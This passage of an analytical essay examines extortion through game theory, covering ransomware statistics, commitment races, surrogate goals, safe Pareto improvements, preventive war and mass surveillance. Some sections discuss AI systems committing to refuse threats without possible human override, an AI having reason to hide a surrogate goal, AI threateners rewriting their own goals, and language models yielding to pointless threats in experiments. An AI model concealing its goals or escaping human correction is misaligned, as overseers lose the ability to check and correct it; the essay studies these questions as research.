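One reason is that victims no longer trust extortionists to keep their promises. When police took over the LockBit gang's servers in February 2024, they found data that the gang had been paid to delete. The same doubt would weaken a demand from the forty people. Some tactics also work less well with repeated use. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that nearly a quarter of victims paid in 2021, when the CL0P gang first stole data from more than a hundred organisations through a single product. By the gang's fifth campaign of this kind, in late 2025, the method was much less effective.

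But the attacks have continued. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives figures for 2025 from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. The proportion of victims who paid fell from 63.8 to 28.8 per cent, but claimed attacks rose by 50 per cent and the median payment more than quadrupled to nearly $60,000. *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026) reports that the gangs' total income fell by only 8 per cent, to about $820 million.

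The chain-store game may explain why refusals have discouraged so few gangs. A gang loses almost nothing when a victim refuses, so b is close to 1. If b were 0.99, ten remaining challengers would hold back only if they were more than 90 per cent sure of meeting a stubborn defender. The victims are also thousands of separate organisations, so a gang learns little from one hospital's refusal about whether the next will pay. A dominant power has a single reputation to protect and can punish those who threaten it, so refusal should deter extortion more effectively for it than for the gangs' victims.

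The ransomware figures have biases of their own. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, reports that the proportion of clients of the security firm GuidePoint who paid fell from 50 per cent to just under 21 per cent in a year. But the later figure rests on 29 cases, of which about six ended in payment, and the firm says it sees mostly severe cases. Such data also omit victims who pay quietly without hiring anyone. Counts of victims often come from the gangs' own websites, which mainly name those who have not paid, so these counts can rise just because more victims refuse to pay.

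Some governments have tried to make refusal compulsory. North Carolina banned its public bodies from paying ransomware gangs in 2021, and Florida followed in 2022. In July 2025 the British government said it would extend a ban to the public sector and operators of critical infrastructure. These rules cover too few victims to show how gangs would react if nobody could pay. Italy and Colombia outlawed ransoms for kidnapping for a time, and Jenkins found that the bans had little apparent effect. He adds that a ban may lead families to negotiate in secret and turn a hostage's relatives into criminals.

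A ban on paying would bind a dominant power's companies and cities more firmly than the power itself. A government that can pass such a law can usually suspend it, and the forty people would expect it to do so if a million lives were at stake.

### When one attack could end the series

Governments can survive kidnappings and ransomware attacks, and so can most of the companies involved. Both models similarly assume that a defender who fights loses a fixed amount and survives to face the next challenger.

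A reputation for refusing is less likely to justify the risk of an attack when the damage would be enormous. Suppose that one refusal would prevent nine later demands of 30 each. Paying all ten demands would cost 300, so if an attack would do damage of 1,000, refusing is better when the chance of an attack is below 30 per cent. For damage of 1,000,000, the earlier figure for mirror bacteria, the chance would have to be below 0.03 per cent. The savings from a reputation for refusing grow with the number and size of the demands, which may be modest even when the threatened damage is enormous.

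A defender that might not survive also has less reason to invest in the future. Kreps and Wilson show that a defender that is only pretending to be stubborn gives in to the first challenger if it gives each encounter less than a certain fraction of the previous one's weight. With the numbers from the earlier example, that fraction is 40 per cent. A government that expected to lose power after an epidemic, or to face an election next month, might easily give the next encounter less weight than that.

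Conceding is not safe either. The power in Treisman's model conserves its strength by conceding, but a group that has been paid still has its pathogen. If payments attracted ten more groups, and each had a 1 per cent chance of releasing its pathogen by accident, the chance of at least one release would be almost 10 per cent even if the power paid them all. Catastrophic stakes therefore make it more dangerous to encourage imitators, as well as making a single refusal more frightening.

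The power would have very little experience to guide it. Ransomware victims learned to refuse from thousands of cases, most of which did limited harm. The power would have to refuse about 99 real threats without suffering an attack to be 95 per cent sure that groups with pathogens carry out fewer than 3 per cent of their threats. If the true rate were 5 per cent, it should expect about five attacks from those 99 refusals. If four threats in five were hoaxes, it would have to refuse nearly 500 threats to reach 99 real ones.

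## Designing an AI system so that threats against it do not pay

A government would have to refuse many threats before anyone could be sure that it never pays. An AI system might convince threateners of this before the first demand, if they could check how its developers built it. Suppose the country hands all ransom demands to an AI that cannot pay, and the forty people know this before they write to it. They could then gain nothing from their threat, and they would lose 200 by carrying it out.

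### How firmly an AI could bind itself

A government's promise to refuse extortion demands depends on people who may change their minds, lose an election or give in to frightened families. An AI's goals need not change with fear or public anger, and outsiders might be able to inspect its code or test copies of it. The government could also hand the decision to the AI and give up the power to overrule it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that an AI might even be able to keep promises that people cannot, such as a promise to forget a secret.

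Nobody can tell from a model's billions of weights how it will answer a ransom demand, and copies of the model may behave differently in situations that look like tests. A short public program that controls the money, and that no other system can override, is a better candidate for inspection.

The same tools help those who make threats. Ransomware works better if the criminals can bind themselves to restore the files, and AI-controlled weapons could back threats with complicated conditions. *Multi-Agent Risks* warns that some commitments are believable only if no human can intervene, so each side has a reason to remove human control. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders were incapacitated. Automatic systems also make mistakes. In 2003 an American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both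 people on board. The system's operators had a minute to stop it, but they trusted it to be right.

### The case for ignoring threats

An agent that considers only the consequences after a threat arrives will give in whenever the risk exceeds 3 per cent. An agent using updateless decision theory instead chooses the policy that would have been best to adopt before any threat arrived, given how others respond to it, and follows that policy even when an exception would turn out better. Refusing can then help even against a single threatener, provided the threatener knows the policy before making the threat, whereas in the chain-store game it helps only if there are later challengers to impress.

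How well this works depends on how many threateners pay attention. Let u be the share of possible threateners who will make their demand whatever the AI's policy is, while the rest make it only if the AI will pay. Let e be the chance that a threatener carries out the threat after a refusal. An AI that always pays loses 30 to every threatener. One that always refuses loses an average of 1,000 × e × u, so refusing is better when

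e × u < 3%.

If e is 5 per cent, refusing is better as long as fewer than 60 per cent of threateners ignore the policy. If threateners have bound themselves to carry out any threat that is refused, the limit is 3 per cent. "Never give in" is therefore a good policy only if most threateners respond to it.

### Threateners who do not respond

Suppose the group connected its canisters to a timer before it knew how the AI would react, and can no longer disconnect it. If the AI refuses now, the loss is 1,000. A group that knew the AI's policy of refusing would not have set the timer, but this one did not know, so the policy does not protect the city.

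The AI can do better than refuse every time. A threatener bound to certain execution gains 30 if the AI pays and loses 200 if it does not. If the AI pays at random 86 per cent of the time, the threatener's average result is

0.86 × 30 − 0.14 × 200 = −2.2,

so the threat is still not worth making. The AI's average loss, however, falls from 1,000 to about 166. This policy needs a good estimate of the threatener's costs. If carrying out the threat cost the group only 50, it would gain almost 19 on average.

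Refusing to pay does not deter a threatener that enjoys the harm, but paying might. Imagine a man who would gain 10 from releasing a pathogen and would accept a payment of 30 not to. Paying him might stop him, but it would encourage other people to pretend that they also want the harm, and an AI threatener could rewrite its own goals so that it really did. The defending AI would have to find out how a threatener came to want the harm, and refuse to pay those that acquired the desire in order to be paid.

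Finally, a threatener may misjudge the target, for instance by suspecting that it secretly makes an exception for very large threats. If the threatener then carries out its threat, the city suffers the full damage, even if the policy was the best one available.

### Racing to commit first

If an AI can gain by committing to refuse threats, a threatener can gain by committing first to carry them out. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) writes that agents that judge actions purely by their expected consequences are both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who might yield, and they yield to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough to make refusing worthwhile. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but they crash if both do so before seeing what the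 other has done.

Whether one side has moved first depends on whether the other learns of its commitment before making its own, not just on the dates. Even if a dominant AI published its policy years in advance, a cult that never read the policy could still bind itself as though the cult had moved first. Great intelligence might be a handicap, because an AI that predicts the cult's commitment may adapt its own policy to it.

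One possible answer is for the AI to commit itself before it simulates the other side. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, proposed this for superintelligent AI. Within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw, and then claimed only that the proposal might stop a small clash between commitments from becoming a disaster. Another option is a compulsory waiting period in which each side can withdraw its commitment after seeing the other's, but a group that has set a timer on its threat does not have to take part.

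Haste also leads to poor commitments. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit early to punishing bullies severely but define bullying slightly differently. Years later they meet, each makes a request it considers reasonable, and their commitments lock them into all-out war. He is not certain that commitment races are a big problem, but he thinks the stakes justify much more work on them.

### Threats and hard bargains

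An AI that ignores threats has to recognise them. Asking whether the other side would still do the harmful thing if it were sure of gaining nothing by it is not enough, because an ordinary haggler would also back down. Suppose a small state owns a mineral that is worth nothing to it and 100 to the dominant power, and refuses to sell for less than 60. The refusal hurts both sides, and the state holds out only because the power might give way. If it were sure that the power would never pay more than 50, it would sell for 50. If both sides ignore such pressure and disagree about the fair price, they will never trade.

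The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested accepting unfair offers only some of the time. If the power thinks 50 is fair and the state asks for 60, the power accepts with a probability just under five sixths. The state can then expect slightly less than 50, so it gains nothing by asking for more, but most sales still go through. The policy of paying a bound threatener 86 per cent of the time works the same way.

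The ROSE value (short for "random-order surplus extraction") is a more general proposal for dividing gains so that threats add little. Suppose a small state controls a dam upstream of the dominant power, which can do nothing but offer money:

| How the state runs the dam | State | Dominant power |
|---|---|---|
| For its own benefit | 50 | 10 |
| For the benefit of both | 30 | 60 |
| To flood the power's farms | 0 | −200 |

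The second option produces the largest total, 90, so the two should agree on it and divide the total with a payment. An older solution, the CoCo value, starts from what would happen if each side tried to do as well as possible compared with the other. The state would do that by causing the flood. Avoiding the flood raises the total by 290, which the two share equally, so the power pays 115 and ends up at −55. The state would earn more if the flood were more destructive.

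Under the ROSE value, the state receives 50, which is what it could get by considering only its own payoff. The power pays 20 and keeps 40. The state's ability to cause the flood doesn't change these amounts, because the state would never choose the flood for its own sake. When both sides can act, the calculation averages over which side goes first.

The ROSE value still leaves some reward for threats. A weapon that does the same damage whatever the target does gains its owner nothing, but one that goes off only if the target refuses, like the group's timer, can gain something. Even then, the reward depends on how much the threatener wants the concession, not on how many people it could kill. The larger difficulty is that both sides have to accept the standard, and the forty people have little reason to accept one designed to give them less.

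### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is meant to limit the damage when a threatener misjudges the AI and carries out its threat. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a page by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of an agent that decides to care strongly about preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across from existing.

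Suppose the country's developers build an AI that cares as much about preventing this sphere as about saving the threatened city, and tell everyone. The forty people can now threaten to make a sphere. The AI pays or refuses exactly as often as it would have if they had threatened the city, so the group's chances are the same. The country's real losses are not:

| Outcome | Threat against the city | Threat to make the sphere |
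|---|---|---|
| AI pays | −30 | −30 |
| AI refuses, group carries out the threat | −1,000 | 0 |
| AI refuses, group backs down | 0 | 0 |

The group has to believe that the AI cares about the sphere. If the group suspects a trick, it will threaten the city instead, and the AI will respond as before because it still cares about the city. Baumann notes that once the AI has the new goal, it has a reason to hide that goal, since revealing it invites threats. Developers should therefore announce the goal before the AI adopts it, or build the AI with the goal from the start.

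The group also needs a reason to switch from threatening the city to threatening the surrogate, and it has none if the AI treats both threats alike. The developers could make the AI slightly less willing to yield to threats against the city. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) mention this option but warn that it changes the AI's behaviour towards threateners who have never heard of the surrogate.

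Baumann wants the change to be "threatener-neutral", neither helping nor hurting whoever makes the threat. If it hurt threateners, they might punish the AI for adopting it by targeting what it originally cared about. A platinum sphere would not be neutral, because making one is legal and would cost the group far less than 200. The group could carry out its threat every time, which would make extortion more attractive. In Baumann (2019), *Surrogate goals and private information*, the threatener also knows things about its own costs that the target does not, such as how third parties would react. That makes it hard to keep the surrogate neutral and still be sure that threats will target it.

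Oesterheld and colleagues use burning money as the surrogate threat. The threatener can lose exactly as much by burning money as by carrying out the original threat. This would suit a company or a rich state, but the forty people do not have 200 to burn, since what they would lose by releasing the pathogen is mostly their lives and freedom. The nearest equivalent would be for them to go to prison voluntarily for life, and the AI would have to want to prevent that as much as it wants to prevent the deaths of a million people.

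The group might also threaten the city and the surrogate together to make its threat as large as possible. Baumann suggests a surrogate without an upper limit, such as ever larger spheres, so that a threatener can enlarge its threat harmlessly. Another difficulty is that a threat to a city, unlike one involving a sphere, also frightens neighbouring countries, which might press the power to give in.

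### Tests with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat a surrogate threat like a normal one. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with a normal threat and an equally expensive surrogate threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn its own money instead.

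Simply explaining surrogate goals to the models and telling them to adopt one worked poorly. Training the models on examples worked much better, as did a three-step method in which the model checked whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, translated that threat into a normal one, and then responded to the translation in a fresh conversation. The fresh conversation matters because the model may be less inclined to give in if its context shows that the threat is harmless.

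Training matched the original responses slightly better, but the three-step method had fewer side effects. When money might burn but nobody was making a threat, the three-step method changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 per cent, depending on the model, while training changed them by about 9 per cent.

The models' ordinary responses to threats were also odd. In early trials, some seemed never to give in. Even strong models often yielded to pointless threats, such as one to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to add instructions against this before they could run their tests. An AI that yields to pointless threats is easy to extort, and a surrogate goal would not help it.

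These results come from models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are far weaker than those of late 2026. The models could only give in or refuse, and no threatener had to choose which threat to make. The experiment therefore supports the claim that developers can give an AI a surrogate goal, but it does not test whether threateners would target that goal.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement. Such an improvement changes how agents' representatives play a game and leaves every party at least as well off as in the original game, however that game would have gone. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the general idea in 2022. Safe Pareto improvements are useful when the parties disagree about what would happen without a deal. If each driver in Chicken expects the other to swerve, for example, neither will agree to toss a coin to decide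 who swerves.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how to help both drivers anyway. The drivers let representatives make the choices and bind themselves to act on the result, with these changes to the payoffs:

| Representatives' choices | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
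| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This does not change the incentives, so a representative who would have dared in the old game should dare in the new one. No result is worse for either driver. When both representatives dare, a lottery gives the drivers about a 42 per cent chance of really crashing. The other payoffs are possible because the second driver can also concede, which gives 8 to the first driver and nothing to himself. He would never choose this without the agreement, under which the first driver shares the 8 with him.

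The result assumes that the players can make binding commitments together, that they never choose an action when another would be better whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The last assumption is the most doubtful for humans, who might take more risks once a crash is less harmful. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the reasoning to other choices between games, where it is sometimes possible to infer that one game has a better outcome than another without predicting how anyone will play them.

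Such improvements are not rare. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games in each of seven sizes and found that letting the players pay each other made improvements both more common and larger. But a game often has several improvements, and the players then have to bargain over which to use. Payments tended to make this bargaining harder.

A different method applies to program games, in which each side submits a computer program that can read the other's. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) proposes programs that renegotiate. These programs first work out what the original programs would have done, and if the result is a conflict, they replace it with something better for both sides. For example, if two AIs each demand 60 units of a 100-unit resource, each would get at least 40, the amount it would have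 received by conceding, instead of fighting. The result assumes that each side can verify how the other's program would have acted without the renegotiation, and it depends on what each side believes about the other.

Renegotiation can encourage extortion. If the group has committed to releasing the pathogen and the AI has committed to refusing, their programs would replace the disaster with a payment between 0 and 30. The group then risks nothing by making a threat, so it has an incentive to make one and to demand more. The AI should renegotiate only with a threatener whose demands would have been the same without renegotiation, which is hard to establish. A neutral surrogate goal avoids this problem because the group still loses 200 when it carries out its threat.

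AIs may not work all this out for themselves. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* argues that skill at bargaining does not necessarily come with other kinds of intelligence. In *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) plans tests to detect models whose reasoning would rule out safe Pareto improvements.

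### When one side is far weaker

Most of these proposals assume that each side can check the other's commitments. A dominant AI might read a cult's intentions quite well, but the cult could hardly read the AI's. The dominant power would keep its best model's weights secret to prevent copying. Even if it published them, a cult of forty people with an older open-weight model could not be sure that it understood the weights, or that they belonged to the model actually making the decisions. A small state's scientists could examine a short public program, but they too would wonder what else the power was running.

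A commitment that the weaker side cannot check does not deter it, however firm the commitment is. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) partly solves this problem by constructing safe Pareto improvements from commitments that the parties can verify afterwards. A small state could watch whether the dominant power kept its word in minor disputes before relying on it in a major one. The forty people expect to make only one demand, so they have no earlier disputes to judge by.

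Even if the weaker side could check everything, it might still reject the surrogate, because humans may be able to overrule the AI. A threat to burn money works only if the AI's answer is final. If ministers can overrule the AI, they will do so as soon as they see that a refusal would not harm them. North Korea would be foolish to exchange its missiles for the ability to threaten an American AI by burning money, unless it was sure that no American could switch the AI off.

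For a surrogate to work without inviting more extortion, the AI would also have to take surrogate threats seriously only from people who could have carried out the real one. Otherwise, people with no weapon would try to extort it by threatening to burn money. The forty people would therefore still have to make their pathogen and prove that they had it, and it could still leak.

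## Disarming and watching potential threateners

If police had raided the forty people's laboratory a year earlier, before they made the pathogen, the country would have faced neither the demand nor the risk of a leak. A dominant power has the same reason to act early against a hostile state that is two years from building its first warhead. Unfortunately, a threat is usually easiest to remove early, when there is the least evidence of it.

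The weaker side may also act early, because a state that expects to lose its weapons, or to see them become useless, has a reason to threaten or strike while it still can. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that one state's bid for a monopoly of power through AI could tempt its rivals to sabotage its projects or attack its data centres. A power may therefore be in more danger while it is gaining dominance than after it has achieved it.

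### When a preventive war pays

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, study states that grow stronger by deciding to arm, as opposed to growing richer. Attacking such a state makes sense only if letting it arm would cost the attacker more than the war. The state also needs a reason to arm. According to Debs and Monteiro's online appendix, the gain from arming does not cover its cost if

δ[w(1) − w(0)] ≤ k,

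where w(1) and w(0) are what the state could expect from a war with and without the new weapons, k is the cost of building them, and δ discounts a gain that comes later.

Suppose a dominant power would lose 100 if a weak state acquired its first nuclear weapons, mostly from having to meet the state's later demands, and would lose 40 by fighting a preventive war. If the power could see everything the state did, it would attack as soon as the state began to arm. Knowing this, the state would not arm, and there would be no war. Debs and Monteiro show that peace prevails whenever arming is perfectly visible.

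Now suppose the state can hide its work, so the power sees no sign of a programme whether or not one exists. If the chance of a secret programme is r, the power's expected loss from waiting is 100r, so it attacks when r is above 40 per cent. When r is just above that level, almost 60 per cent of these wars will be against states that have no programme.

Military superiority makes these mistakes more likely. If better AI reduced the power's losses from the war to 10, it would attack whenever its suspicion exceeded 10 per cent, and up to nine in ten of its preventive wars could be mistakes. These figures leave out the harm to the weak state's people, unless the power cares about them.

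Better intelligence makes war less likely, even if it is imperfect. If a state would gain 60 from its weapons, spend 10 to build them and lose 100 in a preventive war, a 32 per cent chance of discovery is enough to deter it from arming. But this works only if the dominant power leaves unarmed states alone, because a state that expects to be attacked whatever it does gains nothing by not arming.

### Osirak

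On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli fighter planes destroyed a French-built research reactor at Osirak, near Baghdad, before it had started up. The raid took less than two minutes, and no Israelis died. Supporters of preventive strikes often cite it because Iraq still had no nuclear weapon when it fought an American-led coalition ten years later.

Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that the raid caused the delay. In 1979 the Iraqis estimated that the reactor could make about 2 kilograms of plutonium a year, and even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5. Diverting enough for one weapon would have required moving radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times while French technicians were on site. France could have responded by stopping fuel supplies.

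After the raid, Saddam Hussein brought back his leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned, and told him to build a weapon in secret. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the destruction of the reactor while the weapons work went on elsewhere.

The best defence of the raid, by Jeremy Tamsett, is that it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved too difficult to finish by 1991. Reiter replies that inspections would have blocked the plutonium route anyway, and that Iraq had other unsolved problems, such as making the explosive lenses that set off a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used newer Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* and found that the raid did push Iraq onto a slower technical route, but also triggered a covert weapons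 programme that had not existed before. She called the earlier effort "both directionless and disorganized", as quoted in USC Dornsife's account of the raid. Reiter dates Saddam's order to build a weapon to 1979, so he and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about how much the raid started.

In an August 1981 assessment, the State Department judged the setback temporary and thought the raid might have increased Iraq's interest in a bomb, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021). The political scientist Scott Silverstone calls this the preventive war paradox, in which an attack succeeds militarily but leaves the attacker less secure in the long run, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*.

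The effect of a strike may depend on how advanced the target's nuclear programme is. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 policy brief from International Security, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a state just starting its research may give up after a strike because rebuilding looks too expensive, while one that can already make its own nuclear material may speed up. She put Iran in the second group, and the strikes of 2025 and 2026 have not settled the dispute over its programme.

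Prevention is more likely to last against a small group than against a state, provided the police can find the group. A strike on a state's laboratory leaves most of its scientists free to start again, but police who raid the forty people can arrest them as well as destroy the vials.

### Iraq in 2003

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003 to remove weapons that turned out not to exist. According to RFE/RL, Charles Duelfer, who led the search for them, told the Senate that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. His team, the Iraq Survey Group, judged that Iraq had not worked on nuclear weapon design since then.

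The presidential WMD Commission (2005) concluded that American intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgements about Iraq's weapons. They had collected little good information, made serious errors in analysing it, and failed to make clear how much they were assuming. The commission found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence, though its remit did not cover how politicians used the evidence.

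Defenders of the intelligence agencies, quoted in the WMD Commission's full report, asked how anyone could have concluded that Saddam had no weapons of mass destruction. He had used such weapons before, lied about them and obstructed inspectors. Debs and Monteiro expect mistaken wars in this situation, because a state that might be hiding weapons cannot easily prove that it isn't.

Washington also underestimated the cost of the war. At the end of 2002, the White House budget director expected it to cost $50 billion to $60 billion. *Blood and Treasure* (Crawford, 2023) puts American spending on the wars in Iraq and Syria at about $1.79 trillion by 2023, or $2.89 trillion including veterans' care up to 2050. The fighting killed between 550,000 and 580,000 people in the two countries. These totals include the later campaign against Islamic State, but even a fraction of them would have changed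 the calculation about whether to invade.

The invasion ended any chance that Saddam would restart his programme, but sanctions and inspections had already kept it shut for twelve years at far lower cost.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Air forces can bomb a reactor, but a person with a few vials is harder to find. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the broadest case for stopping such people in advance. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

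He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Many cities would have fallen to nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen. This is one of four types of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | "Easy nukes" |
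| 2a | Powerful actors gain by causing mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker |
| 2b | Many people gain by doing slight harm that adds up to disaster | Much worse global warming |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody intends to set off | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

The hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. States cannot now reliably stop small groups from acting, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate. Human motives also vary widely, and some people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He leaves open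 whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Persuading people to be less destructive would do little to reduce the risk from weapons that are easy to make. Bostrom guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because a handful of people might be enough to cause a catastrophe. He finds two general remedies. Preventive policing would catch almost anyone who began preparing an attack, and global governance would restrain states and make each one police its own people. A single superpower could supply the governance if it was dominant enough to impose it on everyone else, which would make that superpower close to a singleton.

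Bostrom imagines an extreme form of preventive policing in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" round the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Bostrom calculates that if this cost $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of its output. For eight billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 figure illustrates how cheap the system might become, and he does not estimate what it would cost to build today.

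### Replies to Bostrom

Bostrom concedes that such a system could protect a despot from rebellion, or let an intolerant majority hunt down people with unpopular beliefs. He also grants that a world government that adopted a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Even if the system's builders kept it switched off, a later ruler could turn it on and misuse it. He still thinks the risk might be worth taking, partly because the system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond.

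Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider an American project to take unilateral control of AI development. In their judgement, the risk of misuse by malicious actors would be low, but the risks of war, of losing control of the AI and of a harmful permanent regime would be high. If they are right, a dominant power could make itself safe from blackmail while becoming a greater danger to everyone else.

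One partial answer is structured transparency, Bostrom's term. Several independent parties would have to agree before anyone could use the system, and each official would see only the facts needed for a decision. This could work well inside a democracy with strong courts, but it would protect foreigners much less, because nobody outside a dominant power could force that power to keep the safeguards.

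Other critics doubt that the danger is large enough to justify the remedy. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Hanson (2018) is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable to easy mass destruction, and warns against relying too much on governance. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. A commenter on another Forum post, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, points out that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if, for example, a technology lets one malicious person start a pandemic that kills billions.

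Few people want a catastrophe, but this is less reassuring about extortion, since most extortionists do not want the harm they threaten. They are also easier to deter than the apocalyptic residual, however. A good chance of arrest before the weapon was ready might deter most of them, so the police would not have to catch every one.

### Narrower controls

Bostrom suggests starting with limited measures in the most dangerous fields. Someone who cannot obtain a virus may try to build it from DNA made to order, so companies that make DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who is buying. Bostrom would go further and leave DNA synthesis to a few closely watched suppliers, instead of letting people own the machines that do it.

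Screening protects little if a buyer can find a supplier that doesn't screen. In 2024 the United States drew up rules requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 the White House ordered officials to revise or replace them. Such rules would not have applied to the forty people, since no government funds them, but a rule requiring every supplier to screen would cover their orders.

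Hendrycks and colleagues propose similar controls on AI. Under what they call compute security, governments would track advanced AI chips and stop smugglers from supplying them to dangerous groups. A trusted computer can help verify a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away.

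Tracking chips does more to prevent groups from training a powerful model than from running one. Training takes many thousands of chips, but a group could run the leading open-weight model on about sixteen. Political will to limit chip sales also varies. In January 2026 the United States relaxed its restrictions on selling Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to China.

The other two controls are information security, which protects the weights of the best models from theft, and AI security, in which companies detect and refuse dangerous requests. Both fail once any developer publishes an equally capable model. If only some developers hold back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, they delay this at most until somebody else catches up and publishes.

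Good security can also make states more suspicious of each other. Barnett and Scher consider a world in which governments restrain each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. Security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, but weak enough for rival governments to see what each project is doing. If it were too strong, those governments would again face a state that might be hiding something.

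### Why an accurate detector accuses the innocent

Narrow controls have another advantage, which shows up in the arithmetic of false alarms. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder whatever the punishment. At exactly one in a million, there would be 8,000 such people among the world's eight billion. Suppose an AI system recognises 99 per cent of them, or 7,920. The results then depend on how often it accuses the innocent:

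| Share of innocent people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 50% |

When a detector is right about 99 people in 100, 9,999 in every 10,000 people it flags are innocent. The last row has far fewer false alarms, but it covers only one round of judgements. If that system judged everyone afresh each day, it could raise nearly three million false alarms a year. In every row, the system would also miss 80 dangerous people.

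How much this matters depends on what happens to the people it flags. Questioning them politely does little harm. Bostrom mentions that frightened governments might lock up anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. In the table, that threshold corresponds to 800,000 innocent prisoners, about a hundred for each real plotter. He thinks the public might accept that ratio after losing a few cities.

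Superhuman analysis could greatly improve these numbers. Three independent checks that each wrongly flag one innocent person in 100 would together flag only one in a million, while still catching 97 per cent of the dangerous people. An AI could investigate 80 million people one by one, which no police force can do. But the checks would not be fully independent. A vaccine researcher who reads about deadly viruses, buys laboratory equipment and writes angry messages about the government may look suspicious on every check.

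The AI would also have very few real cases to learn from, and plotters could use their own AI to look ordinary. If someone won't decide to release a pathogen until next year, his messages today can't reveal that decision, however well an AI reads them. Physical preparations are better evidence than thoughts, because making a weapon takes equipment, materials and time.

That is why it helps to watch fewer people. Suppose 100,000 customers a year order DNA that could be part of a dangerous virus, and ten of them mean harm. A system that catches nearly all ten and flags one innocent customer in 1,000 would raise about 100 false alarms. A supplier could telephone all of the roughly 110 flagged customers. About one in eleven of them would be dangerous, compared with one in a thousand flagged people when the same system is used on everyone.

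The case of Iraq suggests where better analysis would help in dealing with states. An AI that reported honest probabilities would have shown the president how much the agencies were guessing, and it might have avoided their errors of reasoning. But it would have needed better sensors or inspectors on the ground to make up for the lack of good information. It might have put the chance of a nuclear programme at 20 per cent, which would favour waiting if the harm from war were 40 and attacking if it were 10.

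### When prevention only moves the conflict earlier

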